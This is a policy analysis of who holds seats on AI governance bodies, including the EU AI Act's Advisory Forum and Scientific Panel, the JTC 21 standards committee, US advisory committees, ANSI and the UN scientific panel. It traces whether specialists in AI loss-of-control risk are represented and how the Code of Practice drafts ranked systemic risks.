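Members may not be employees of an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. This keeps companies from judging their own models, but it also excludes their safety staff, who have often seen first-hand how advanced models misbehave. The rule does not mention donors, so a salary paid by philanthropists would not by itself disqualify an applicant, but she would have to declare any interest that might reasonably appear to compromise her.

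The greater obstacle for her is that members speak only for themselves, and Article 68 forbids them to take instructions from anyone. She could bring her knowledge of loss of control to the panel, but her non-profit couldn't send her there to represent its position.

A minority of members can still get something done. If three members request it, the chair may arrange a hearing with stakeholders, and the hearing's conclusions become public. If a third of the members support a request for information about a model, the AI Office has to consider whether the Commission should demand that information from the company. On a full panel, a third is 20 people, while a qualified alert needs 31. Members can begin work on an alert without a request from the AI Office. The Commission also pays members who lead or contribute to tasks that the AI Office requests, whereas members of the Advisory Forum are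 unpaid.

### Annex III: four interests with a budget

Article 5 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) requires the European standards bodies to "encourage and facilitate" the participation of all relevant stakeholders, including small firms, consumers, and environmental and social groups. The list is not exhaustive, so an AI safety organization could also qualify. But the bodies must encourage participation in particular through organizations that receive EU funding, and Annex III provides for only one such organization for each of the four named interests.

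To qualify, an organization needs a mandate from national non-profits in at least two thirds of the member states, currently 18 of 27. Organizations that represent consumers, the environment or social interests must also be independent of industry. The applicant's non-profit could not qualify however many mandates it collected, because its subject is not on the list. The Commission can adapt some of the criteria, but adding a fifth category would take new legislation.

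Even a fifth category might stay empty for years, because an AI safety organization would first have to find counterparts in eighteen countries. Consumer associations existed across Europe long before Annex III. The requirement is a reasonable check on whether a group speaks for anyone besides its own staff, but it also means that the EU supports interests that have already overcome much of the problem Olson described.

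*Annex III organizations*, by KAN, a German body that deals with workplace safety in standards, questions whether consumers, environmentalists and workers are the only groups that need this help. Recognized interests receive money as well as access.

| Interest | Organization | Average yearly EU grant |
|---|---|---|
| Small firms | Small Business Standards (SBS) | €1.65 million |
| Consumers | ANEC | €1.37 million |
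| Environment | ECOS | €833,000 |
| Workers | European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | €366,000 |

The four grants total about €4.2 million a year for all standards work. SBS receives action grants, which pay for particular activities, while the other three organizations receive operating grants, which help keep them running. The European Union cannot automatically reduce an operating grant when renewing it, so an organization can plan more than a year ahead. The European Commission reports that EU funding covers most of these organizations' participation costs. If an experienced employee costs €90,000 a year, even the unions' grant pays for four people. The applicant's non-profit would have to raise the same amount from donors.

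The Annex III organizations also have considerable access. The Commission has to consult them on its yearly work programme for standards as well as on individual requests. They can join any CEN or CENELEC technical body without applying, according to ECOS's *Greater civil society and SME inclusion in international standardisation* (2025), and their experts have equal rights in the working groups that draft the text. CEN-CENELEC also describes a procedure that lets the three organizations representing consumers, the environment and workers submit a formal opinion.

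They don't get a vote, however. Since a 2022 amendment, only representatives of the national standards bodies may decide whether to accept a Commission request or adopt the resulting standard. A group without Annex III status can try to influence those votes from within a national committee, but few public-interest groups manage it. ANEC complains in CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012* that their representation on these committees remains limited in many countries.

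The applicant has one other route. Under Article 5, the standards bodies must also encourage research centres, universities and "other legal entities" to join technical work in an emerging area if they have taken part in a related EU-funded research project. It would be easy to describe AI as an emerging area, so if her non-profit had been a partner in a European project on AI safety, it could ask for a place on those grounds. This might get it into the meetings but would not pay for its time there.

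JTC 21 takes a broader view of who should participate. CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization*, which the committee's inclusiveness group wrote in 2024, calls for a balance among industry, academics, public authorities, professional associations, small firms, consumers, trade unions and environmental interests, "as well as other relevant NGOs". The applicant would fall into this last, unspecified category.

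All these protections weaken when a standard is first drafted outside Europe. About 40 per cent of the harmonised standards cited in EU law are identical or nearly identical to texts from the international bodies ISO and IEC, according to ECOS. The European rules on inclusiveness do not cover the agreements under which CEN and CENELEC cooperate with those bodies. To take part directly, an organization has to apply to each international committee separately and be approved, and even then it can comment but not vote. If JTC 21 adopted an international text on AI, much of the argument over its wording would already have taken place under those weaker rules.

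These rules may soon change, because in October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 one. On behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software, Adach (2026) welcomes the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* as a way to open the system to more groups. The proposal would give European and national standards bodies a stronger duty to ensure effective participation by small firms, civil society, academia and public authorities, according to *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (EUbusiness, 2026). "Civil society" is a wider term than the present list and could include AI safety groups.

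Funding may not follow, though. SBS and two other small-business groups warn in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) that the proposal seems to limit the recognized small-business organizations to standards the Commission has requested. If even SBS has to defend its existing grant, a newcomer can't count on getting one. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text.

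### The American test of viewpoints

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most committees that advise the US government. It requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the work the committee has to do. An agency could satisfy Article 67 by looking at where members work, but the American act also requires it to consider their views.

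This looks like the applicant's best chance of a guaranteed place for her concern. If a US agency set up a committee on the safety of advanced AI and appointed nobody who took loss of control seriously, she could argue that an important point of view was missing, though it is much less certain that a court would help her. She couldn't claim the seat for herself, since anyone who held that view could fill it.

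The consumer group Public Citizen made a similar argument about a federal committee on microbiological criteria for food, such as acceptable levels of bacteria. The committee had members from government, universities and the food industry but nobody from a consumer organization. In *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods* (1989), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the claim two to one, and each judge wrote a separate opinion.

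Judge Friedman considered the committee's work technical and thought its members could serve consumers' interest in safe food without coming from a consumer group. Judge Silberman thought courts shouldn't decide such claims, because the relevant points of view are "virtually infinite" and choosing a fair balance among them is a political judgment. Judge Edwards dissented because he thought the committee's advice affected public policy on food safety and consumers were entitled to someone who would speak for them.

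The case is a close parallel because safe food is about as diffuse an interest as safety from an engineered epidemic. An agency could adapt Friedman's reasoning and tell the applicant that the computer scientists on its committee don't want to lose control of AI either. That is true, but a committee whose members all want to avoid a catastrophe can still be one-sided about how likely one is and how much people should give up to prevent it.

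The plaintiffs did better in *NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund v. Barr* (2020). The US attorney general had appointed a commission to study policing, and all eighteen members came from law enforcement. Judge Bates, of the federal trial court in Washington, held that courts could apply the fair-balance rule and that the commission violated it. The commission's task included relations between the police and the public, yet it had no members from civil rights groups, criminal defence or community organizations. The judge later let the commission publish its report, with a notice that the commission had not complied with the act.

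How a balance rule applies depends largely on how a court understands the committee's job. In *National Anti-Hunger Coalition v. Executive Committee* (1983), anti-hunger groups objected that a committee made up largely of business executives might recommend cuts to food programmes. The Washington appeals court accepted the committee's membership because President Reagan had asked it for advice on managing government more cheaply. An agency could defend the membership of an AI committee in the same way by asking it only for advice on "adoption" or "competitiveness", even if the advice ended up affecting safety.

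Courts also disagree about whether they should apply the rule. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi applied it in *Cargill v. United States* (1999), although it found nothing wrong with a panel of scientists that lacked industry members. The federal appeals court for the western states declined to apply it in 2008, when public health groups sought representation on trade committees, because it found no usable standard for deciding which views those committees needed. The applicant would also have to show standing to sue. American courts are usually reluctant to hear a complaint about a harm that everyone shares equally, so she would do better to argue that the agency had denied her organization's view fair consideration.

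### ANSI's limits on each category

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the private organizations that write many US standards. Its *Essential Requirements* set numerical limits that the European rules lack. No interest category should hold more than a third of the places on a committee that writes a safety-related standard, or a majority on any other committee. An organization can ask ANSI to approve a different formula, and if its committee is out of balance, it has to look for participants from other categories.

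On a committee of thirty, producers could therefore have ten places if the standard concerns safety and fifteen if it doesn't. Whether an AI standard counts as "safety-related" may affect the outcome more than how any category is defined. A standard for documenting an AI model might not seem safety-related, but engineers could rely on the documents to notice that the model has started to evade its operators.

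The organization that writes the standard also defines the categories. It must consider at least producers, users and people with a general interest, and it can add others. ANSI's suggestions include insurers, labour and the directly affected public. The applicant would probably come under general interest, where the limit would apply to her too. If an AI safety foundation paid for twelve people to join a thirty-member committee on a safety standard, and all twelve counted as general interest, that category would be over the limit.

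ANSI's rules require the committee to consider written objections and provide a right of appeal. These protections help someone with an unpopular concern more than the numerical limits do, since a member needs no allies to write an objection.

### Selection for the UN scientific panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Under its resolution, the Secretary-General proposes forty people after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them to serve in a personal capacity. The selection criteria are outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and balance in geography and gender. No more than two members may have the same nationality or affiliation.

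The epidemiologist has a better chance of a seat under the resolution's phrase "related fields" than under Article 67. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest but doesn't exclude company staff, so a safety researcher at an AI company could join the UN panel but not the EU's. The limit on affiliations would prevent one wealthy institute from taking a large share of the seats.

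The panel deals only with the non-military domain. Its members could study how a terrorist might use AI to make a pathogen, but a government's military use of the same technique would seem to be outside their remit. The resolution also does not reserve a place for any particular risk, so a panel of forty could meet every criterion without including anyone who works on loss of control.

| Rule | What officials compare | A seat for someone concerned only with these risks |
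|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 67 | Commercial and non-commercial interests; small and large firms | Allowed, in competition with all other non-commercial applicants |
| AI Act, Article 68 | Expertise, independence, nationality and gender | Allowed for an expert; hindered for an organization's spokesperson |
| Regulation 1025/2012, Article 5 and Annex III | Small-firm, consumer, environmental and social interests | Allowed, but hindered by the lack of a grant and recognized status |
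| Federal Advisory Committee Act | Points of view, in light of the committee's job | Possibly required if the job covers these risks, but courts may not enforce it |
| ANSI | Each interest category's share of a committee | Allowed, usually as general interest |
| UN scientific panel | Expertise, geography, gender, nationality and affiliation | Allowed for an expert |

### Two forums with identical shares

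Two hypothetical forums each have 174 members, with 44 from large firms, 43 from small firms and start-ups, 45 from universities and 42 from civil society. Each therefore has 87 commercial and 87 non-commercial members. In the first, twenty members work on loss of control: ten from civil society, eight academics and two start-up founders. In the second, specialists in copyright, hiring software and medical devices hold those twenty seats, and nobody works on loss of control.

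An official checking the two lists against Article 67 would find the forums equally well composed, because their shares are identical, every member has expertise in AI, and commercial and non-commercial interests are balanced.

Suppose a US agency had created the forums and a court was willing to apply the American rule. The first forum would probably pass. But a sceptic could object if all twenty specialists thought disaster was likely and nobody on the forum had studied the subject and concluded otherwise. A specialist in loss of control can conclude that the danger is remote, so the number of specialists doesn't show whether the forum includes different views.

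The second forum's result would depend on what the agency had asked it to do. If the agency had asked for general advice on AI in business and public services, a judge would probably find enough variety among 174 people. If it had asked how to test whether advanced models can escape their operators, having no one who works on that question would be much harder to defend. Even then, the agency might reply, as Friedman did about food, that a cybersecurity professor could cover it. Adding one credible specialist would greatly improve the agency's legal position, and adding nineteen more would improve it only a little, though it might change the discussion far more.

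The second forum could result from chance rather than hostility. Suppose that 700 people apply for the 174 seats and that the officials choose without regard to subject. If five of the applicants work on loss of control, there is about a 24 per cent chance that none gets a seat. If fourteen do, the chance falls below 2 per cent. Under a pure category rule, the applicant could therefore improve the odds for her cause by persuading other people in her field to apply.

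### The case for counting categories

A journalist with a list of members and their employers can check a category rule in an afternoon. To check a viewpoint rule, the journalist would have to read what all the members had written and decide which of their differences mattered. Officials would have to do something similar before making appointments. They might ask candidates what they believe about AI risk, and candidates would soon learn which answers helped. A government that disliked warnings about AI could use the same questions to screen out people who give such warnings.

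A category rule also limits capture, meaning control of a body by the interests it is supposed to advise on. Thirty AI company employees who disagree sharply about open-source models might look balanced to someone who counts opinions, but ANSI's limit would allow only ten of them on a thirty-member safety committee. ANSI gives approval by two thirds of those voting as an example of consensus. Under that threshold, if all thirty members voted, the ten could not pass a standard alone or block one that the other twenty supported.

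These advantages depend on labels that are accurate and public. A consultant may count as a small firm while working mainly for a large one, and a company may fund a non-profit that shares its views. At JTC 21, the European Commission can see which national body appointed an expert but not whom the expert works for, and the code of conduct restricts what members may reveal about each other's affiliations. Without information about employers, clients and funders, a category rule is little easier to check than a viewpoint rule. Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to name their clients.

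Legislators could keep the categories and add a short list of subjects that the members must cover between them. A forum might be required to include at least three people who have worked on the risks of biological misuse and three who have worked on loss of control, whether they came from companies, universities or non-profits. Anyone could check this against published CVs, and officials would not have to ask candidates how worried they were. Deciding which subjects belong on the list would be hard. Specialists in election interference, child safety and mass unemployment could make a good case for inclusion, and a list long enough to satisfy everyone would leave the Commission about as free to choose as it is now.

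## Membership lists: who holds the seats

To check an AI body's members against a list of subjects, people need to know who the members are and what they work on, which they can't always see. Some bodies publish their members' names. For JTC 21, even the European Commission says it has no official figures on whom the members work for. Most published totals sort members by type of employer, so readers can find out how many seats went to companies but can't easily tell how many went to people concerned about a particular risk.

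### The Advisory Forum's 174 seats

The European Commission chose 174 of more than 700 applicants for the Advisory Forum, or slightly fewer than one in four. The Forum also has five permanent members, according to the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA, 2026), so it has 179 members in total.

ECNL counted 36 of the 174 members, about 21 per cent, as coming from registered non-profits, and treats these as the groups that promote rights and the public interest. Registration is a rough test because many trade associations are also registered non-profits. If any are among the 36, the public-interest share is lower. The count also probably excludes any university researcher who studies AI disasters, who might be the applicant's closest ally on the Forum.

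No count is available of how many of the 174 members work mainly on catastrophic misuse or loss of control, which is the figure the applicant would most like to know. The Commission and ECNL have published totals, but these are not broken down by subject and give no basis for an estimate. The Commission refers readers to its Register of Commission Expert Groups for the members' names.

A reasonable rule for the count is to include an organization if its own website lists catastrophic misuse or loss of control as a main concern. This would include the applicant's non-profit but not a consumer association that once signed an open letter about AI.

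Some cases would remain doubtful under this rule. A large university would fail the test based on its website, even if its member on the Forum came from a small AI safety centre there. An AI company might pass because it promises in its mission statement to keep advanced AI under control, even though it sells the systems that worry the applicant. ENISA, the cybersecurity agency, works on attacks against infrastructure, but most of those attacks have little to do with AI. It would be best to report such cases separately, because a few universities and companies could easily double a small total.

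In November 2026, the members chose two co-chairs to represent the Forum's views for two years. Laura Lázaro Cabrera, who represents the non-commercial side, directs the Equity and Data programme at the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe. Catarina Nunes Santos, who represents the commercial side, is chief operating officer and chief compliance officer of Starkdata, a Portuguese company that sells AI-powered predictive analytics, according to the European Commission. Neither works for a large AI developer or for an organization devoted mainly to catastrophic risk. Without knowing who else stood, it is hard to say whether members preferred the co-chairs' fields of work or just the individuals.

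An organization without a seat might still attend meetings, since the AI Office can invite observers and already has one.

### The leaders of the Scientific Panel

The Scientific Panel has 60 members, the most its rules allow. The European Commission says they have experience in frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and societal impact, but does not give the number of members in each field.

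The panel's two leaders have backgrounds much closer to the applicant's than the Forum's co-chairs do. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was the founding executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, which studies dangers that could end civilization or humanity, including advanced AI and engineered epidemics. He later led a Cambridge research programme on the long-term effects of AI. The vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, is an economist who became executive director of The Future Society, a non-profit that works on governing advanced AI. He has also represented Belgium on JTC 21.

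These two careers suggest that in the EU, people who worry about catastrophic risk have gained influence mainly as experts. If they had applied to the Forum, Ó hÉigeartaigh would presumably have counted as academia and Moës as civil society, and each would have competed with everyone else in that category. The Commission appointed the panel's members for their expertise, and the panel's work concerns general-purpose models and systemic risks, so specialists in such risks had an advantage. Their rise is what one would expect given the panel's legal task, so a lobbying campaign isn't needed to explain it.

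But it does fit Jack Walker's account of patrons. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, also co-founded the Cambridge centre. Without donors like him, there would be fewer institutes where people could build such a career, and fewer candidates with the right credentials for governments to appoint. People who think catastrophic risks already get too much attention can reasonably cite the panel's leadership as evidence.

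But the two leaders hold only two of the panel's 60 seats, and the other members could outvote them if most thought loss of control was a remote danger. Moës also does not sit on the panel as a spokesperson for The Future Society.

### Two counts of JTC 21

JTC 21 publishes no list of its members. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (January 2025) tried to reconstruct one. The campaign group searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", added people whom other users' posts clearly described as involved, and found a few more through conference profiles and similar pages. The resulting list has 143 people.

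| Group | People | Share of 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together had 78 people, or 55 per cent. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, but most of these companies had only one person. A few of the largest American and Chinese firms had several. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the committee. At least two members worked for DIGITALEUROPE, a technology lobby group in Brussels.

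On 14 March 2025, JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent out a questionnaire on members' nationality, gender and the interests they represented. According to the European Commission's account of the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half of the experts.

The European Commission has given both answers. In January 2025, its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants". Thirteen months later, the Commission cited the questionnaire to the European Ombudsman. The membership may have changed in the two months between the first statement and the questionnaire, but the two counts could differ even if nobody had joined or left.

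One reason is that they use different categories. Corporate Europe Observatory's figures leave 65 people, or 45 per cent of the sample, outside corporations and consultancies. Suppose that the 29 people in the last row are mostly public officials, staff of standards bodies and independents, and that seven of the 24 consultants work alone and ticked "independent" on the questionnaire. Counting those seven as independents would turn a corporate majority of 78 to 65 into a minority of 71 to 72. Corporate Europe Observatory groups consultants with corporations because many of them work for corporate clients, whom they don't have to name publicly, though a consultant who works for a different client every month might sincerely disagree with that grouping.

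The online search also missed many of the committee's members. The Commission said there were more than 200 registered experts. If there were exactly 200, and everyone in the sample was a member, Corporate Europe Observatory missed 57. Corporations and consultancies would then hold 39 per cent of the places if none of those 57 came from them, and 68 per cent if all of them did, so the count doesn't show whether they have a majority.

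Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to assume that some groups report their membership online more than others. I'm less sure. A consultant can win clients by advertising a role in writing the EU's AI standards, while a civil servant gains little from doing so. A company might also prefer not to advertise how many people it has sent, which could bias the count the other way. Nobody can tell how large either effect is without the full list.

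The questionnaire has a similar weakness, because people can ignore it. Suppose JTC 21 had 110 members from corporations and consultancies and 90 others. If 40 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second replied, the smaller group would make up 55 per cent of respondents, with 54 answers to 44. A trade unionist led the task group that sent the questionnaire, and people who care about inclusiveness may have been more willing to fill it in. The results are on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders cannot check how many people replied.

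I suspect that the committee is split almost evenly between people with a commercial employer or client and people without one, and that which side appears larger depends on how a few dozen consultants are classified. Either way, the Commission's "more than half" combines four groups that have little in common. A market surveillance official, a robotics professor and a children's rights campaigner are all outside industry, but none of them can represent the other two or the applicant.

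Neither count has a category for catastrophic risk. The first place to look for specialists in it is among the 13 people from civil society, where the Commission mentions organizations that work on children's rights, equality and the auditing of algorithms. Moës's work for Belgium suggests that specialists can also join through a national standards body, and a search by type of employer would not identify someone like him as one.

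In addition to its point about technical expertise, the Commission says that companies are the main users of the standards. Both are good reasons to have many industry engineers on the committee, but not to draw so many of them from the same few companies.

### The committees behind the votes

Each national standards body decides how to vote on JTC 21's drafts in a "mirror committee", so the membership of those committees matters too. A few countries publish their membership lists, and Corporate Europe Observatory reviewed the French, British and Dutch ones.

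Industry held more than half the places on the French, British and Dutch lists. In France, civil society had 4 per cent of the places and academics and researchers had 18 per cent. Two of the 89 British members came from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry, and the list included more branches of Philips than civil society organizations. These figures are more reliable than the count of JTC 21 because they come from published lists. They suggest that civil society is less well represented among those who decide how to vote than among those who write the drafts.

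A large company can join the standards body of every country where it has a branch. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about meetings where people from seven countries made much the same point. This looked like consensus until it emerged that they all had the same line manager. The expert was anonymous and the group campaigns against corporate lobbying, so the story could be an extreme case. But Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organization BEUC, also described seeing experts from different countries defend each other's comments when they worked for the same company.

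Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. In February 2024 the Irish standards body and Microsoft hosted a plenary in Microsoft's Dublin office. When asked about a conflict of interest, the Commission replied that the national body chooses the venue and that a university hosted the next plenary, in Bath. Heads of delegation have to present their country's agreed position, which limits what an employer can gain from the post. One JTC 21 expert thought there was still room for influence: "You can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object."

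A membership list also gives little information about who does the work. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people keep track of AI standards and at most five write them. On a committee of a hundred, the applicant could be one of the five if she had the time, but a member whose employer never released her for meetings would be listed in the same way. The organizations with Annex III status have made good use of the fact that so few members do the work. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and the consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group.

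The evidence on the international standards that JTC 21 may adopt is older and more discouraging. The latest ISO figures that Corporate Europe Observatory could find came from a 2004 study, in which non-governmental organizations made up 3 per cent of participants. At the time of Corporate Europe Observatory's research, a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired the international committee on AI. JTC 21's published work plan named editors for seven international standards, six of which had an editor from a company.

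### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory first tried to get better information from the Commission. It sent written questions in December 2024 and met officials in January 2025. In May it asked for documents showing the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, along with agendas and minutes from the working group that handles risk management. The Commission answered in August that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the affiliations.

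By then Corporate Europe Observatory had complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The Ombudsman cannot investigate CEN and CENELEC because they are private organizations, so the complaint, dated 16 July 2025, concerned the Commission's supervision of them. The group argued that if harmonised standards are part of EU law, the public should know who writes them. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, make the minutes and working documents public, and do more to balance the interests on the committee.

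The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. The Commission had earlier said that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho said she thought this was difficult to reconcile with recent court rulings. She asked the Commission thirteen questions and requested to inspect documents, including a list of JTC 21's members with their affiliations.

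Her ninth question was how many members represented industry, consultancies, other private entities, public authorities, civil society and academic institutions. The Commission replied on 12 February 2026 that it held no official statistics on this, and offered the questionnaire results instead. Its officials can see only which national body appointed each expert, so to compile the statistics the Commission would have had to ask more than 200 people where they worked, directly or through CEN and CENELEC.

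This gap matters because the Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC requires them to report every six months on how they have ensured an appropriate representation of stakeholders. Those reports are hard to assess properly without knowing whom the experts represent. For example, an official could read that three consumer experts had joined without learning whether thirty people from one company had also joined.

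In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman welcomed what she had learned about the Commission's monitoring and its efforts at inclusiveness, but the reply had not satisfied her on openness. She asked for a meeting about what legal means the Commission had to make the standards bodies more transparent. She noted that the Court of Justice had ruled on access to finished standards but had not decided whether the public interest might also require access to minutes or lists of participants. This left the question more open than the Commission's narrow reading of the ruling had suggested.

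Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of their standards before approving them, and that it is working to increase civil society's participation. She also encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to make the standards bodies more transparent, and suggested ways to do so. Two days later, the Ombudsman published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), with the request for transparency in the title.

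The Ombudsman found that the Commission had acted properly, but supported Corporate Europe Observatory's main demand in a suggestion. The Commission doesn't have to follow the suggestion, and it says that how CEN and CENELEC organize themselves is an internal matter for them. The finding also doesn't establish whether industry has a majority on JTC 21.

If the standards bodies published everyone's employer, the argument over the two counts could end quickly. The applicant would learn less, because she would still have to look up what each of the academics and civil society experts works on, but with names and employers she could begin.

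### What public lists revealed about fisheries

Unlike JTC 21, the EU's eleven fisheries advisory councils, which advise the Commission, have a numerical quota and members whom outsiders can count. Their rules reserve 60 per cent of the seats for industry and 40 per cent for other interest groups. *A Wide Net?* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026) summarizes a study of all eleven councils by Transparency International EU, an anti-corruption group.

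Industry held 78 per cent of the seats and other interests 22 per cent. Non-governmental organizations had 12 per cent, slightly more than civil society's share in the online count of JTC 21. On the council for the north-western waters, industry's share was 83 per cent.

A quota can go unmet for years even in a well-established system, but having one made the failure easy to prove. Nobody could show in the same way that 36 non-profits out of 174 is too few for the Advisory Forum, because the AI Act sets no minimum for them.

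The summary does not explain why the other interests fell so far short. Industry may have kept them out, or too few organizations may have wanted the seats or been able to afford the travel. The reason matters to anyone who wants to reserve seats for specialists in loss of control. An enforced quota would solve exclusion, but if the problem is money, the reserved seats would stay empty or go to whichever group had a donor.

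The study also found that the industry seats are divided unevenly. Small-scale fishers operate 77 per cent of the EU's fishing fleet but hold 8 per cent of all council seats, and two councils have none. Counting boats exaggerates the mismatch, because a small boat lands far less fish than a trawler. Still, a council could meet its industry quota without appointing one small-scale fisher. The applicant could be left out in the same way on the non-commercial side of the Advisory Forum.

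### The UN panel and American bodies

Bodies outside the EU are just as hard to count by subject, though some of them publish short lists that anyone can read through.

| Body | Appointed or launched | Size |
|---|---|---|
| US National AI Advisory Committee | April 2022 | 27 members |
| US AI Safety Institute Consortium | February 2024 | More than 200 organizations |
| US AI Safety and Security Board | April 2024 | 22 members |
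| UN scientific panel on AI | February 2026 | 40 members |
| US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology | March 2026 | 13 members at first |

The UN panel's forty members include Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned for years that people could lose control of advanced AI. As on the EU's Scientific Panel, a leading voice on this risk has a seat because of his scientific standing. His membership doesn't show how many of the other 39 members share his concern.

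The US Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute Consortium to help develop ways of testing AI. The consortium admitted organizations that could contribute to the work, rather than rationing places by category. Its members included METR, a non-profit that tests whether models have dangerous capabilities. With more than 200 members, the consortium could admit a small specialist group without turning anyone else away, but a single place in so large a body carries very little influence.

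The AI Safety and Security Board, which advised the Department of Homeland Security on AI in critical infrastructure, had 22 members. Thirteen ran companies, three were public officials, and six came from non-profits or universities. Those six included the heads of two civil rights organizations but no one from a group devoted mainly to catastrophic risk.

Yet two of the company heads, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, had publicly agreed with the applicant that the danger was serious. Both signed a 2023 statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Counting members by employer groups them with the heads of an airline and an oil company, while counting by stated concern would group them with the applicant, even though their companies build the systems she fears and would have to pay for many of the safeguards she might propose.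 Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, is hard to classify on the National AI Advisory Committee for the same reason.

These lists don't show whether any of them raised the subject in a meeting, or whether the officials listened. But their presence shows that a body without an AI safety organization may still have included people who took the danger seriously.

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology covers all of science, but AI companies are prominent on it. Its first thirteen members under President Trump's second administration were nearly all technology founders, executives or investors, among them Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. None came from a civil rights group or an organization that works mainly on AI risk. The Homeland Security board had already lost its members in January 2025, when the department ended all memberships on its advisory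 committees, nine months after it announced the board's 22 names.

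## Case reports: how the bodies have handled catastrophic risk

Drafts, agendas and participants' accounts give some evidence of whether anyone brings up loss of control in a meeting and whether the text changes when someone does, which a list of members can't show. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the fullest record. It went through three public drafts and a final version between November 2024 and July 2025, so readers can follow a single risk from one version to the next.

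### Who wrote the Code of Practice

The EU AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose models (Article 53), and extra duties if a model poses a systemic risk (Article 55). The Code of Practice sets out how to meet both, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

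Torchio and Goodger (2025) of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, point out in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* that no EU legislation regulates how officials should develop such a code. The Commission could therefore largely choose its own procedure. It appointed thirteen experts to draft the text, according to Euronews (2025), and some 1,000 participants could give feedback in plenary sessions and workshops. The experts ran four working groups. The chairs included Yoshua Bengio (who now also co-chairs the UN scientific panel), the computer scientist Nuria Oliver and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. They served as independent experts and did not represent industry or civil society.

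The AI Office admitted nearly 400 organizations, so the hypothetical applicant wouldn't have had to compete for a seat. Her difficulty would have been that someone else was writing the text she commented on.

### From six named risks to four

The first draft listed six systemic risks for companies to assess. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, they were cyber offences; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; the automated use of models for AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. Loss of control and discrimination had the same status in that draft.

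Recital 110 of the AI Act, an explanatory paragraph adopted by the Parliament and the member states, mentions biological and nuclear risks, "unintended issues of control", and harmful bias and discrimination. Elected politicians had already put all of these on the agenda, and the experts had to decide how much weight to give each.

The second draft, in December 2024, sorted the risks into two tiers. Companies had to identify and mitigate "systemic risks", such as nuclear risks and loss of human oversight. They had to do much less about "additional risks for consideration", which included threats to fundamental rights, infrastructure and public security. The tiers therefore did not neatly separate catastrophic risks from risks to rights. Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal, not optional* dates the two tiers to the first draft, but both Corporate Europe Observatory and Torchio and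 Goodger date them to the second.

Google and Microsoft then asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move to the optional tier, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*. That investigation, by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl, draws on the companies' confidential lobby papers. The third draft, in March 2025, made the change. Under that draft, a company would have to check for discrimination only if it could reasonably foresee the risk and the risk was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

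The final Code appeared on 10 July 2025. Torchio and Goodger welcome it for no longer distinguishing between systemic risks, and report that signatories must analyse whether other risks, such as major accidents or harm to mental health, are systemic in scope. However, the Code still treats some risks differently. Its first appendix names four that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Torchio and Goodger want the AI Office to add discrimination to this list.

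| Version | Loss of control and biological or nuclear misuse | Large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Named systemic risks | Named systemic risk |
| December 2024 | Mandatory tier | Mandatory tier |
| March 2025 | Mandatory tier | Optional tier |
| July 2025 | Named risks that signatories must always assess | Not named; companies analyse whether it is systemic |

### The rights groups' objections

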